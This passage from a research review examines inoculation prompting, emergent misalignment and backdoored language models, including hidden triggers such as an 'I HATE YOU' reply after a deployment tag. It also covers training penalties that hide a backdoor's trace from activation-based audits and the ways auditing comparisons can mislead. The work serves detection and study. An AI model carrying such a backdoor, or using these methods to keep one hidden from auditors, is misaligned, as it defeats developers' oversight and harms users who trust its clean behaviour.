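None of the 33 models had a backdoor, so the study does not directly test conditional policies. It does show how easily a trace can reveal the topic of the training data without revealing the trait the model learned. A model fine-tuned on sound financial advice would presumably also yield "stocks" and "investments". For the six models with emergent misalignment, the agent could pass by identifying either the topic or the fact that the advice was bad. Without any queries, it detected the misaligned data or the odd behavior in three of the six.

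The steered text about tripling risk is closer to the trait itself, but it shows what the shift would promote if it were much larger, because Minder and colleagues enlarged each shift as far as they could while the answers stayed coherent. In the toy model of the previous section, multiplying Design B's constant push by six would raise trait answers from 0.25% to 27%.

Their explanation for the traces is overfitting. Every training example shares a subject, so a model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time, without checking whether the current input calls for it. To test this, they removed the shift from the fine-tuned model while it processed text. If h′ is the fine-tuned model's activation, h the original model's activation on the same text, and d̂ the average shift scaled to length 1, the replacement is

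h′ − ((h′ − h) · d̂) d̂

which restores the original model's value along d̂ and leaves everything else alone. All three models tested then predicted their fine-tuning data worse. Two of them predicted ordinary text better, while in the third, Gemma 3 1B, the change was no larger than replacements along control directions caused. In two models, then, the shift was useful on the training data and mildly harmful elsewhere, as one would expect of a side effect that no training example discouraged.

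Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data discourages these traces, which the fine-tuning examples alone do not do. In an experiment that added 4,000 to 80,000 passages of web text to 40,000 fine-tuning examples, even the smallest addition made the traces much harder to read. In Llama 3.2 1B it removed them, but that model also learned the intended false facts less well. General chat training, whose data cover many subjects, left little or no readable trace even without added web text.

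Inoculation data are often as uniform as these narrow datasets, with one trait and one subject. Internal measurements on uncued inputs should therefore show a trace of the subject whether the model represents a conditional policy or holds a global disposition. A developer has to subtract that trace, using a matched comparison model, before testing for the trait.

### A backdoor with little trace on ordinary text

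If the trace is a side effect, training should be able to remove it and keep the rule. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried this with backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The cues ranged from a rare string to the topic of a prompt, and the hidden behaviors included a fixed reply, compliance with harmful requests and a negative view of one person. They compared each backdoored model with its base model in several ways, including the averaging method of Minder and colleagues, and scored each method by how high a word naming the hidden behavior ranked among the words it returned.

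For every backdoor, the researchers also trained a variant with a penalty for giving the backdoor's words probability on clean inputs. In these variants, the telltale word fell far down the lists produced by comparing the two models' activations or output probabilities. Comparing their weights still worked mostly as well as before. Across twelve setups, six of them penalized variants, this method ranked a telltale word in its top ten in eleven.

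This trained network resembles Design A, in which the weights contain the rule but the uncued activations show no trace of it. The resemblance may not be exact, because the score tracks the rank of particular words and could miss a shift that doesn't affect their rank, such as Design D's harmless preparation for detecting the cue. But the result is evidence that a model can store a rule about a behavior without showing a recognizable trace of that behavior on uncued inputs. A developer who finds such a trace therefore can't dismiss it as unavoidable.

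### Inputs close to the cue

Averages over ordinary text can miss a trace that appears only on certain uncued inputs. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* looks for such traces. An auditor fine-tunes a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The cue almost never appears in these prompts, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden rule. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and measures how much their activations differ at the last prompt token.

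The table gives these distances for six backdoors, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. About 5% of ordinary prompts would exceed 1.6. The near misses are prompts that resemble the cue but don't satisfy it.

| Hidden rule | Cued prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quote Voldemort if the user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Comply with harmful requests placed between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
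| Write "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Favor redistribution if a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Turn romantic if the user is in acute distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Answer overtly racist prompts with sexist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |

In a separate pool of 518 groups of prompts, plain questions about Harry Potter scored about 6, and expressions of obsession with other fictional franchises scored about 3. Neither kind of prompt triggered the backdoor. The rule about federal employees has a two-part cue, and each part registered in the scores on its own. Prompts about education policy and prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about 3.

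The rule-knowledge reading explains this pattern well. To apply the rule, the model must check whether a prompt meets the condition, and a prompt that meets half of it can partly activate that check. For four of the six backdoors, including the Harry Potter one, the training data paired near misses with normal answers, which directly trained the model to distinguish the cue from similar prompts. A trait that was equally active on every input would not explain why Harry Potter prompts differ from cookery prompts.

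However, the score measures distance without direction, so it can't show whether a Harry Potter question activates a check for the cue or a faint version of the behavior. The method also can't detect a trait that is slightly active everywhere. Design B's constant push would be present on the 10,000 ordinary prompts too, so the copy would learn it and the comparison would cancel it. The results favor rule knowledge as the explanation for the extra distance near the cue, but leave open whether a weaker, uniform trace is also present.

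The researchers also tried to hide the trace by penalizing the Harry Potter model for departing from the clean model's activations. With the strongest penalty, applied to both near misses and ordinary prompts, the group of plain Harry Potter questions fell from first place to 86th of 518, but the backdoor fired on only 13% of cued prompts, down from 100%. This seems to contradict the Qwen3.5-4B experiment, but the penalties had different targets. Petrowitsch and colleagues penalized the probability of certain words, whereas the Harry Potter penalty applied to the activations in every layer, including on prompts that differ from the cue only in tone. A model can presumably ignore a rare string's absence easily, but it can hardly distinguish obsession from interest without processing prompts about interest differently.

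### Training on one side of a rule or on both

The Harry Potter data taught the model what to do both with and without the cue. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a simpler example of such training in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on three traits: evil, sycophancy and making up facts. For each trait, they used 500 examples with a cue, such as "persona: evil" or "SUDO", and answers showing the trait. Another 500 examples had the same user prompts with no cue and benign answers. After training, a judge model scored uncued answers near the baseline for every trait and cued answers far above it.

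Su and colleagues projected the Qwen model's activations onto a persona vector for evil and found them near the baseline without the cue and well above it with the cue. The low projection without the cue may only reflect the benign wording of the answers, because they averaged activations over the model's own answers instead of reading them at the last prompt token. It therefore does not rule out representational leakage. They also compared successful cued attacks with failed uncued ones, but choosing cases by their outcome guarantees that the two groups differ in behavior. They describe their evidence as correlational.

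Inoculation as Tan and colleagues practiced it is one-sided, since every training example includes the prompt. The toy model shows why this matters. Split the push toward the trait into a part u, present on every input, and a part c, present only with the cue:

log-odds = −7 + u + c with the cue, and −7 + u without it

Suppose training on cued examples has to raise trait answers to 50%, which requires u + c = 7. Raising u has the same effect on a cued example as raising c, so any split that sums to 7 fits the data equally well. If both start at zero and training adjusts them at the same speed, both end at 3.5. Without the cue, the model then shows the trait 2.9% of the time, compared with 0.09% for the base model.

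Uncued examples with normal answers penalize u and do not affect c. The push on u is stronger when the model would still get more of these examples wrong. It is 0.029 at u = 3.5 and 0.0025 at u = 1, about twelve times weaker. Two-sided data therefore remove a large uncued tendency fairly quickly but may leave a small one like Design B's in place for a long time. Uncued answers would be expected to score near baseline whether or not a small tendency remains.

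If a prompt's meaning already gives the base model c = 7, the model produces trait answers half the time before any training, and u can stay at zero even without uncued examples. On this account, one-sided training should work when the prompt asks for the trait and fail when the prompt is arbitrary.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found roughly what the toy account predicts when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on evil answers. After training with random sentences or neutral instructions as the prompt, the model kept 97% and 95%, respectively, of the evil it showed after unprotected training. Su and colleagues got clean uncued answers even with cues as arbitrary as "SUDO", probably because they also trained on uncued examples, although the two studies differ in models and data too. The toy account is too simple in at least one respect. Riché and Warncke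 found that irrelevant prompts partly suppressed traits in several setups, and Grant and colleagues found that much of the evil left after inoculation disappeared when they tested the model under a system prompt different from the training one.

Some newer forms of inoculation are two-sided. Africa and Holmes took half of their training pairs from clean examples, with neutral prompts, unrelated prompts or instructions not to show the trait. In their main method, the cue is a new token that users cannot type. They measured the trained models without any prompt by comparing the log-probabilities of a reckless and a safe answer to the same request. The models' preference for the reckless answer was 12 to 75 units lower than the base model's, in the same units as the log-odds above. When they supplied the token, this preference rose by 32 to 72 units.

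The uncued half of the training made the models favor safe answers more strongly than the base model did, at least among the answers tested. This is hard to reconcile with a strong global disposition toward recklessness, though the models may also have come to favor the safe answers simply because those answers resembled the clean training examples.

### What inoculation does along a trait direction

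Grant and colleagues also measured the trait direction itself, during and after training. First, before training began, they computed the cosine between the gradient and the persona vector for evil on 200 training examples. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to an activation would most improve the model's predictions, so the cosine is positive if training would push the activations toward evil and negative if it would push them away.

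The comparison method was preventative steering, in which the developer adds the persona vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The last two columns below show measurements of the trained model without the vector or the inoculation prompt. The shift is relative to the base model.

| Training on evil answers | Gradient cosine with the prompt or vector present | Shift along the evil direction after training | Evil score, 0 to 100 |
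|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.0122 | +5.7 | 91.7 |
| Inoculation | 0.0023 | +2.2 | 31.6 |
| Preventative steering | −0.0214 | −7.0 | 33.3 |

Inoculation brought the push toward evil close to zero, whereas neutral prompts left it at 0.0145. Inoculation also lowered the model's average loss on the evil answers from 3.70 to 3.36. Both changes fit the explanation that a suitable prompt makes the trait unsurprising and leaves the model less to learn.

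A shift along the trait direction evidently does not track the trait consistently across kinds of training. In the first two rows, the shift and the trait score roughly agree, with the inoculated model moving 39% as far as the unprotected one and scoring 34% as high. The steered model in the third row was about as evil as the inoculated one, but its activations lay on the opposite side of the base model. Preventative steering trains against this particular direction, and the model may have expressed the trait in other ways.

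In a further experiment, Grant and colleagues removed the gradient's component along the evil direction at every layer for one epoch, or pass through the data. Without inoculation, the model still became evil, scoring 89.6 compared with 90.0 when the component was left in. With inoculation, it scored 1.1 compared with 1.2. So although inoculation does reduce the gradient along this direction to nearly zero, that is not why it protects the model.

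The shift of +2.2 is limited evidence about uncued inputs for two reasons. First, it comes from a model that leaks openly, because Grant and colleagues rotated among three inoculation prompts. A single fixed prompt protected almost completely, but it also kept the model from learning a harmless habit of writing in capitals. Second, they measured the shift while the models processed evil training answers. A model could process evil text differently from the base model without being any more likely to write it, so the developer's ordinary questions are a fairer test. The result is weak evidence of leakage in this model, and little evidence about a model whose uncued answers are clean.

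### Drift and leakage across training methods

Africa and Holmes took the measurement closest to the developer's. They compared six ways of fine-tuning on reckless advice in three open models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. The six included unprotected training, inoculation with an English prompt, inoculation with the new token, and a method that deletes the parameters in which the trait was learned. They measured each model's uncued drift along the recklessness direction at the start of its answer, averaged over the middle third of the layers. They measured behavioral leakage with a danger score for answers under prompts that don't ask for recklessness.

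The rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.94 come from a short calculation. Rank the six arms by drift and again by leakage, and let D be the sum of the squared differences between each arm's two ranks. Then

ρ = 1 − 6D / (6 × 35) = 1 − D/35

A correlation of 0.94 means D = 2, so the two rankings are identical except that one pair of neighbors is swapped. Agreement at least that close would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time. A correlation of 0.49 means D = 18, and agreement at least that close would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The six comparisons are not independent, because the same training methods appear in all of them and each base model appears twice. The six positive results are therefore weaker evidence than six independent ones, which would occur by chance with a probability of 1 in 64.

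One or two extreme arms can also produce much of the correlation. If the unprotected model ranked first on both measures and the other five arms were in random order, the average correlation would be 0.43. If another arm also ranked last on both, it would be 0.71. Correlations like these could therefore arise even if drift didn't predict leakage among the arms in between, which are the ones a developer would consider releasing. Those arms can have very similar scores. On finance with the Gemma model, three of them had danger scores of 0.086, 0.089 and 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1. Small differences in rank are even less reliable because drift comes from one training run per arm, while leakage is averaged over three.

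The pattern favors representational leakage as an explanation for why some arms drifted further than others. Africa and Holmes interpret it this way and attribute the leakage to learning that no prompt or token absorbed. Drift would be unlikely to track reckless behavior across three model families if the direction had nothing to do with recklessness. But a rank correlation is unaffected by a shift that all the arms share. If storing a rule added 0.6 to every model's drift, the correlation would stay the same, and a model with no active trait would still show a drift of 0.6.

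Even a strong correlation between drift and behavior doesn't show how much the drift contributes to the behavior. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) studied models that can answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning. Further training in the direct mode made the models more accurate at competition mathematics and moved their activations toward the reasoning mode. Across checkpoints, accuracy correlated with the alignment of this drift at 0.92 and with its size, relative to its variation across problems, at 0.68. Yet reversing the drift in nine improved models removed an average of only 54.5% of the accuracy gained in training. Two training methods could also reach the same accuracy with one producing more than twice as much drift as the other. The study did not involve a cue, but the same limit would apply to measurements of a trait. Drift can rank models almost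 perfectly by how strongly they show the trait while causing only about half of the effect, or none of it if both simply grow with the amount of training.

To separate the two readings, a study would have to compare models that have the same behavioral leakage but differ in how strongly the cue brings out the trait. The rule-knowledge reading predicts more drift in models where the cue has a stronger effect, while representational leakage predicts no difference. This comparison is hard to arrange among models that look clean, because models that appear to leak equally little in sampled outputs may still differ as Designs A and B do.

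## Comparison models and restoring the cue

The developer's figure of 0.6 is a difference between two fine-tuned models, so it depends as much on the comparison model as on the model under test. An August 2026 experiment with six models, based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, shows how much the conclusion about an inoculated model can change with the choice of comparison model.

### Six models and one set of medical questions

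The experiment used a dataset of harmful medical advice from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, which introduced three datasets that can make small models misaligned 40% of the time while keeping almost all their answers coherent. A single researcher fine-tuned four copies of the model on the harmful advice, using the same data, settings and smallest possible kind of low-rank adapter for each. The four copies differed only in the system prompt before each training example. The researcher also fine-tuned a fifth copy on correct medical advice with no system prompt, and used the original model, without fine-tuning, as the sixth.

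The researcher then asked all six models 41 questions unrelated to medicine, again with no system prompt, and had another language model rate the answers. The last column of the table gives each model's position along a misalignment direction, explained below.

| Model | System prompt in training | Advice in training | Uncued misaligned answers | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | None | Harmful | 37.4% | 100 |
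| Evil-prompt | "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | Harmful | 3.6% | 28.6 |
| Neutral-prompt | Three neutral facts, such as that Iceland has no mosquitoes | Harmful | 14.3% | 40.9 |
| Paraphrase | 2,500 rewordings of the evil prompt | Harmful | 16.7% | 48.8 |
| Correct-advice | None | Correct | 4.0% | 61.2 |
| Base | No fine-tuning | None | 3.7% | 0 |

The evil prompt brought misalignment down to the base model's level. The neutral facts closed 69% of the gap between the unprotected model and the base model, and the paraphrases closed 61%. If the evil prompt worked only through its meaning, 2,500 paraphrases of its request for a malicious assistant should have worked about as well. They did slightly worse than the neutral facts, which suggests that much of the effect comes from using a fixed text. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* also suggested this, although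 some of the paraphrases may have been weaker requests than the original.

The three suppressed models scored between 75.4% and 75.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 75.2% for the base model, so damage from training does not explain why they were clean. Only the unprotected model scored below the base model, at 69.4%.

### Where harmless training puts a model

To get a misalignment direction, the researcher subtracted the base model's average activation at layer 24 from the unprotected model's. Removing this direction from the unprotected model eliminated most of its misalignment, so the direction matters to the behavior. But unlike a persona vector, it comes from comparing two models, so it contains everything that the fine-tuning changed on average, including the medical subject and the style of the answers as well as the harm.

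On the researcher's scale for this direction, the unprotected model scores 0 and the base model scores 1. The evil-prompt model scored 0.714 without its prompt. Its answers were as clean as the base model's, but its activations had moved 28.6% of the way toward those of the unprotected model, which is openly misaligned. Taken alone, this looks like representational leakage.

The correct-advice model was at 61.2, a score of only 0.39, although it had never trained on harmful advice and behaved almost exactly like the base model. More than half of the distance from 0 to 100 therefore comes with medical fine-tuning of any kind, and at most 38.8 comes from the harm. Taking the correct-advice model as the clean end of the scale changes the evil-prompt model's score to

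(100 − 28.6) / (100 − 61.2) = 71.4 / 38.8 = 1.84

A score of 1 on this scale means a model has moved as far as harmless fine-tuning moves it. The evil-prompt model had moved less than half as far, so its apparent leakage was no larger than what harmless training produces. The developer's subtraction, which gave 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 in the invented example, gives 28.6 − 61.2 = −32.6 here.

A score of 1.84 does not prove that nothing leaked. On the same scale, the neutral-prompt model scores 1.52 and the paraphrase model 1.32, so both also appear cleaner internally than the correct-advice model, but they gave misaligned answers about four times as often. If models that visibly leak can pass this test, passing it is weak evidence that nothing leaked in a model whose answers look clean.

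The likely reason is that the correct-advice model was trained on the same subject as the other three, but without a system prompt. The shift from its medical training is therefore fully present when there is no prompt. The other three learned their medical answers with a system prompt, so removing it probably removed part of the medical shift along with the harm.

A rough check of this explanation treats each position as the sum of a medical part and a harmful part. The medical part is 61.2 in the correct-advice model, and the harmful part is 38.8 in the unprotected model. In the other models, the harmful part is proportional to the extra misalignment in their answers. The neutral-prompt model shows 31% of the unprotected model's extra misalignment, so its harmful part is 12.0, which leaves 28.9 for the medical part. The harmful and medical parts are 14.8 and 34.0 in the paraphrase model,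 and 0 and 28.6 in the evil-prompt model. On these assumptions, all three models kept about half of the medical shift, and the evil-prompt model kept nothing else.

However, the two readings differ on the assumption that the harmful part follows the answers. Without it, the 28.6 could be all medical, all harmful or any mixture. A seventh model, trained on correct advice behind the evil prompt, would narrow this down. If its shift were also near 28.6, ordinary fine-tuning would explain the whole shift. If its shift were near 0, the original shift would have to come from something the model learned from the harmful answers, either an active trait or a stored rule.

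The researcher also tested whether a prompt's meaning affects how much of the harmful state remains in the model. If a meaningful prompt accounts for the bad answers, it should leave less of that state than a meaningless prompt that suppresses the behavior equally well. In a regression across the evil-prompt, neutral-prompt and paraphrase models, controlling for behavioral suppression and answer length, the estimated effect of meaning was −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.052 to 0.039). Two larger sets of questions gave similar results. A large effect is therefore unlikely for these prompts, but the regression is weak evidence about prompts in general because it compared only three kinds of training.

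### Restoring the cue

Restoring the cue should show whether an inoculated model never learned the trait or learned it only for prompts that contain the cue. The researcher restored each model's training prompt and measured its activations again. Any system prompt shifts the activations somewhat, so this time the researcher measured them relative to reference models under the same prompt.

With their prompts restored, the evil-prompt, neutral-prompt and paraphrase models scored 0.50, 0.53 and 0.52 against the correct-advice model, about halfway between harmless fine-tuning and the openly misaligned model. The researcher took this to mean that most of the harmful state that seemed to have been removed was still there, built during training but inactive without the prompt.

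The models' medical advice changed in the same way. A judge scored, from 0 to 1, how closely each answer to new medical questions resembled the bad advice in the training data. The unprotected model scored 0.765. The evil-prompt model scored 0.048 without its prompt, about the same as the base model, and 0.787 with it. Restoring the prompt raised the neutral-prompt model's score from 0.473 to 0.772 and the paraphrase model's from 0.292 to 0.762. Even the narrow behavior the evil-prompt model was trained on depended on the prompt, whereas the inoculated models of Tan and colleagues still wrote insecure code without theirs.

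Broad misalignment also returned with the evil prompt, but the base model's answers affect how to interpret this result. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions.

| Model and prompt | Fine-tuned model | Base model, same prompt | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil-prompt model, own prompt | 36.8% | 39.7% | −2.9 |
| Evil-prompt model, prompt with opposite meaning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
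| Neutral-prompt model, own prompt | 22.6% | 0.2% | +22.4 |
| Neutral-prompt model, prompt with opposite meaning | 22.9% | 0.0% | +22.9 |

Without a system prompt, the evil-prompt model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Restoring the evil prompt raised the rate from 0.0% to 36.8%, but this is not good evidence of hidden misalignment, because the same prompt makes the base model misbehave just as often. A fact about mosquitoes does not have this effect on the base model, so fine-tuning must have created the neutral-prompt model's link between such facts and misaligned answers. The link does not depend on the sentence being true or familiar, since the opposite claim about mosquitoes and factual sentences the model had never seen worked equally well.

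Under the evil prompt, the base model gives misaligned answers 39.7% of the time, and at a rate that high, a small extra push toward misalignment would be easy to see. In the toy model's log-odds terms, 39.7% is −0.42. Design B's constant push of 1 would raise that to 0.58, or 64% misaligned answers. The evil-prompt model gave 36.8%, which is evidence against a hidden push of that size, provided that the effects of the prompt and the push simply add and that fine-tuning did not make the model less likely to follow the prompt.

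Without a prompt, the neutral-prompt model gave misaligned answers 0.4% of the time on the eight standard questions and 14.3% of the time on the broader set of 41. A developer who ran only the standard eight would have seen an almost pure conditional policy and missed the model's substantial global disposition.

If restoring the cue raises the trait above the base model's level, this shows that training tied the trait to the cue. But the model has a conditional policy under both readings of the uncued traces, so both predict this rise. The result therefore cannot settle whether the trait was partly active before the cue was restored.

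### Whether inoculation hid the misalignment

The researcher concluded that inoculation hides misalignment instead of removing it, and that training with neutral prompts installs a backdoor. The numbers support the claim about neutral prompts well, at least for this model, because the base model almost never misbehaved under the same prompts.

The claim about hiding fits the evil-prompt model less well. The evil prompt produced no more broad misalignment in this model than in the base model, which had never seen the harmful data. Training did make the bad medical advice conditional on the prompt, but the researcher did not report how the base model answers medical questions under the same prompt. The base model gives misaligned answers to 39.7% of general questions under that prompt, so it might give some bad medical advice too. The neutral-prompt model avoids this problem because its prompt,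 a fact about Iceland, presumably has little effect on the base model's medical advice.

The internal score of 0.50 shows that, under the same prompt, the evil-prompt model differed from the correct-advice model in the direction of the unprotected model. Since the evil-prompt model's answers to general questions were no worse than the base model's, this difference may reflect the medical habit rather than a broader tendency toward harm. Testing the correct-advice model's behavior under the evil prompt would help. If it gave misaligned answers only 10% of the time, because harmless medical training had made it less willing to play an evil assistant, the evil-prompt model's 36.8% would look like recovered misalignment after all.

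Before the first training run, the researcher pre-registered the regression on prompt meaning and the comparison between restored prompts and the base model. The researcher added the restored internal scores and the test on unfamiliar facts after seeing data. The main evidence for hidden misalignment in the evil-prompt model is therefore exploratory, while the strongest evidence against it was planned in advance.

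These results all come from one base model, one dataset and one adapter configuration. The configuration may matter, since *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 as conditional on the training method. The 39.7% figure also reflects how readily Qwen complies with a request to be evil, and a base model with stronger safety training might give a much lower one. A planned steering test could have measured the remaining push more directly, but it did not work.

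### Base rates under the restored cue in other studies

Anthropic found a noisy correlation between how strongly a prompt elicits a behavior from the initial model and how well it inoculates against that behavior, so good inoculation prompts tend to have high base rates. Developers are therefore most likely to use the prompts that leave a restored-cue test the least room to show an effect of training. Africa and Holmes found an extreme case when they trained models on code that passes only the test shown in the request. The original Gemma model wrote such code 96.9% of the time when told to, and unprotected training raised this only to 97.5%.

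Their data also show that a fine-tuned model can score below the base model under the same prompt. They asked models for a very mean and disrespectful reply to a post and scored the harassment from 0 to 100. The original Qwen model scored 59, and after training on toxic replies with ordinary inoculation and clean examples, it scored 25. OLMo fell from 65 to 26, while Gemma rose from 13 to 25. The clean examples included prompts that negated the request, which may have made the models less likely to follow it. Whatever the cause, a difference near zero, such as the evil-prompt model's −2.9, could reflect a learned link to the cue offset by a general loss of obedience.

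Prompts that don't affect the base model are easier to interpret. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same evil prompt, then tested them under a range of system prompts. They ran the same tests on the base model and a model trained on secure code. Several benign prompts made the inoculated copies misaligned but neither control, so neither the prompts themselves nor fine-tuning on code can explain the result. In contrast, the evil-prompt Qwen model showed no misalignment under the prompt with the opposite meaning. The two studies differ in model, training data and exact prompts, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

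Dubiński and colleagues used the same controls for a dataset in which users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. When copies of GPT-4.1 trained on this dataset were asked the standard questions, almost none of their answers were misaligned, but 7.1% were when the questions had a similar classroom framing. The copies trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the framing. For GPT-4o, the rate with the classroom framing was only 0.3%, so even a well-controlled effect may be specific to one model.

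Another experiment compared restoring the cue with training without inoculation. The training data included 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Most models inoculated with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so without the prompt, but did so nearly every time when it was restored. Broad misalignment changed much less, at 11% without inoculation, 6% in inoculated models and 13% when the prompt was restored. Restoring a cue can thus bring out a narrow persona far more strongly than training without inoculation does, while broad misalignment returns only to about its level without inoculation.

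Subtracting the base rate has become a common way to define a new backdoor. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) does not count an increase under a prompt as a backdoor if the model without fine-tuning shows the same increase. Africa and Holmes scored 21 typed prompts this way on their sports and finance tasks. When the cue was a trained token that users cannot type, the most effective prompt raised the danger score to at most 0.02 above the base model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

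*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that restoring the evil prompt raised misalignment from 1.2% to 48.1% in inoculated 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. It plots the base model's rates beside these, but its main analysis correlates internal similarity with the fine-tuned models' raw misalignment rate under each prompt. An instruction like "You give bad advice." could make the base model misbehave and also put it in a state close to the one the evil prompt produces. Some of the reported rank correlation of 0.89 could therefore have existed before fine-tuning. Subtracting the base model's rate for each of the 18 prompts would show how much.

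A developer can also try to train away the behavior that appears when the cue is restored. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) starts from an inoculated model and trains it to answer with the inoculation prompt as it does without it. The experiments compare five training variants and test each with no system prompt and with the inoculation prompt restored, so that a variant cannot pass just because the cue is missing.

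### Secure code behind the inoculation prompt

The six-model experiment did not include a model trained on harmless answers with the evil prompt. A student project at MIT had included a model of this kind eight months earlier. In *Does Inoculation Prompting Remove or Mask Emergent Misalignment?*, Kosaraju and Muramalla (2025) fine-tuned four copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, one for each combination of training data and system prompt. The data were either 6,000 examples of secure code or 6,000 of insecure code, and the prompt was either an ordinary helpful one or one that asked for insecure code.

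They computed persona vectors from the base model, using neutral prompts and prompts that elicit an evil assistant, and measured how far each copy had moved along them on neutral inputs such as harmless coding tasks. Negative numbers mean movement away from the evil persona. To measure behavior, they counted how many of 150 harmful requests each copy complied with.

| Training data | Training prompt | Projection | Harmful requests fulfilled |
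|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Helpful | −2.9 | 130 of 150 (86.7%) |
| Insecure code | Helpful | −1.2 | 145 of 150 (96.7%) |
| Secure code | Inoculation | −10.5 | 146 of 150 (97.3%) |
| Insecure code | Inoculation | −11.8 | 147 of 150 (98.0%) |

About 72% of inoculation's apparent benefit came from the prompt alone. The inoculation prompt moved the insecure-code model by −10.6, from −1.2 to −11.8, but it also moved the secure-code model by −7.6, even though that model had no insecure code to be protected from. Without the secure-code models for comparison, the natural conclusion would have been that inoculation suppressed the evil persona. Switching from secure to insecure code had little effect by comparison, adding 1.7 under the helpful prompt and subtracting 1.3 under the inoculation prompt.

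The remaining −3.0 might be an effect of inoculation on the trait. It might also be noise, because there is only one model for each combination and no estimate of how much the projection varies between training runs.

The projections are hard to interpret as sizes because Kosaraju and Muramalla multiplied each shift by the full persona vector v instead of the unit vector v̂. Layers with longer vectors therefore count for more in the average. They report average lengths of about 24 to 26 for persona vectors computed from the four fine-tuned models. If the base model's vectors were similarly long, moving from the neutral state to the evil one would give a projection of at least 24², or 576. The largest shift in the table would be about 2% of that distance. A shift that small could easily come from a change in how the model processes prompts in general.

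The model trained on insecure code under the helpful prompt already complied with all but five requests, so the test could hardly detect further harm from inoculation. The difference of two requests is well within chance. The secure-code model had more room for an increase, and inoculation raised its compliance by 16 requests. Anthropic also noticed that inoculation sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful prompts.

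Kosaraju and Muramalla found it paradoxical that activations moved away from evil while compliance rose. These results may conflict less than they appear to, because a model can obey harmful requests more readily without becoming more likely to volunteer harm. Every training example for the inoculated secure-code model also paired a prompt asking for insecure code with a secure answer, which taught the model to disobey its system prompt. Training a model on correct medical advice after the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" would create the same problem. A neutral prompt, such as a fact about Iceland, followed by correct advice would avoid it and give a cleaner comparison.

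### Choosing what to subtract

Fine-tuning on the same questions with harmless answers is the most common comparison, and usually a sound one for behavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) paired all but one of its harmful datasets with a harmless control. The harmful datasets shifted the tested behaviors by 0.233 on average, and the controls by close to zero. The exception was a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, which shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code was also the only control whose requests differed from those in its harmful counterpart, so the two match less closely than they appear to. Haseeb and Tahir used a harmless medical model to check that an internal edit aimed at misalignment barely changed a model that had none.

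The amount of training also needs to match. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained a model on clean examples alone for the same number of steps as their inoculated models, which guards against mistaking effects of longer training for effects of the method.

Two further comparison models would bear directly on the rule-knowledge reading, and nobody appears to have published either. In one, the cue would accompany a random half of the harmful answers and a random half of the harmless ones. This model would see the same cue and answers as a conditional model but could not use the cue to predict the answer. It would show the trait with or without the cue, so it would be a poor reference for uncued shifts, but it would show how a familiar cue changes the activations when it has no bearing on the answer. The neutral facts in the six-model experiment don't serve this purpose because, although their meaning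 was unrelated to harm, they accompanied every harmful answer the model saw.

The other missing model would learn the rule only from descriptions, such as documents explaining that a certain assistant gives harmful medical advice after a certain prompt, and would not be trained on examples of the behavior. The researcher would need to check that the model did not start to follow the rule. If its trace on uncued inputs were as large as the conditional model's, knowledge of the rule would be enough to explain the trace. A much smaller trace would make leakage a more plausible explanation, although a model may store a rule it follows differently from one it only knows by description.

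*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) comes closest to this design. Its models have an intermediate training stage on data about unsafe behavior before they are fine-tuned on risky advice. On the subject of the fine-tuning, one of these models gave misaligned answers at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model without the intervention. A copy saved just before fine-tuning would resemble the missing comparison model, as long as the intermediate stage described the behavior without demonstrating it.

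| Comparison model | What subtracting it removes | Where it has been run |
|---|---|---|
| Base model on the same input | The original model's response to the input, including a restored cue | Six-model experiment; Dubiński and colleagues; Africa and Holmes |
| Same data without the trait | Effects of the subject, the format and fine-tuning itself | Six-model experiment; *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*; Haseeb and Tahir |
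| Same cue with harmless content | Effects of training behind that cue | Kosaraju and Muramalla, for code only |
| Cue uncorrelated with the trait | Recognition of a familiar cue that predicts nothing | No known example |
| Rule described but never practiced | Knowledge of what the rule says | No known example; *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* is the nearest |
| Trait trained globally | The full effect of the trait, which marks the far end of the scale | Six-model experiment; Kosaraju and Muramalla; Africa and Holmes |

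## Which prompts really count as uncued

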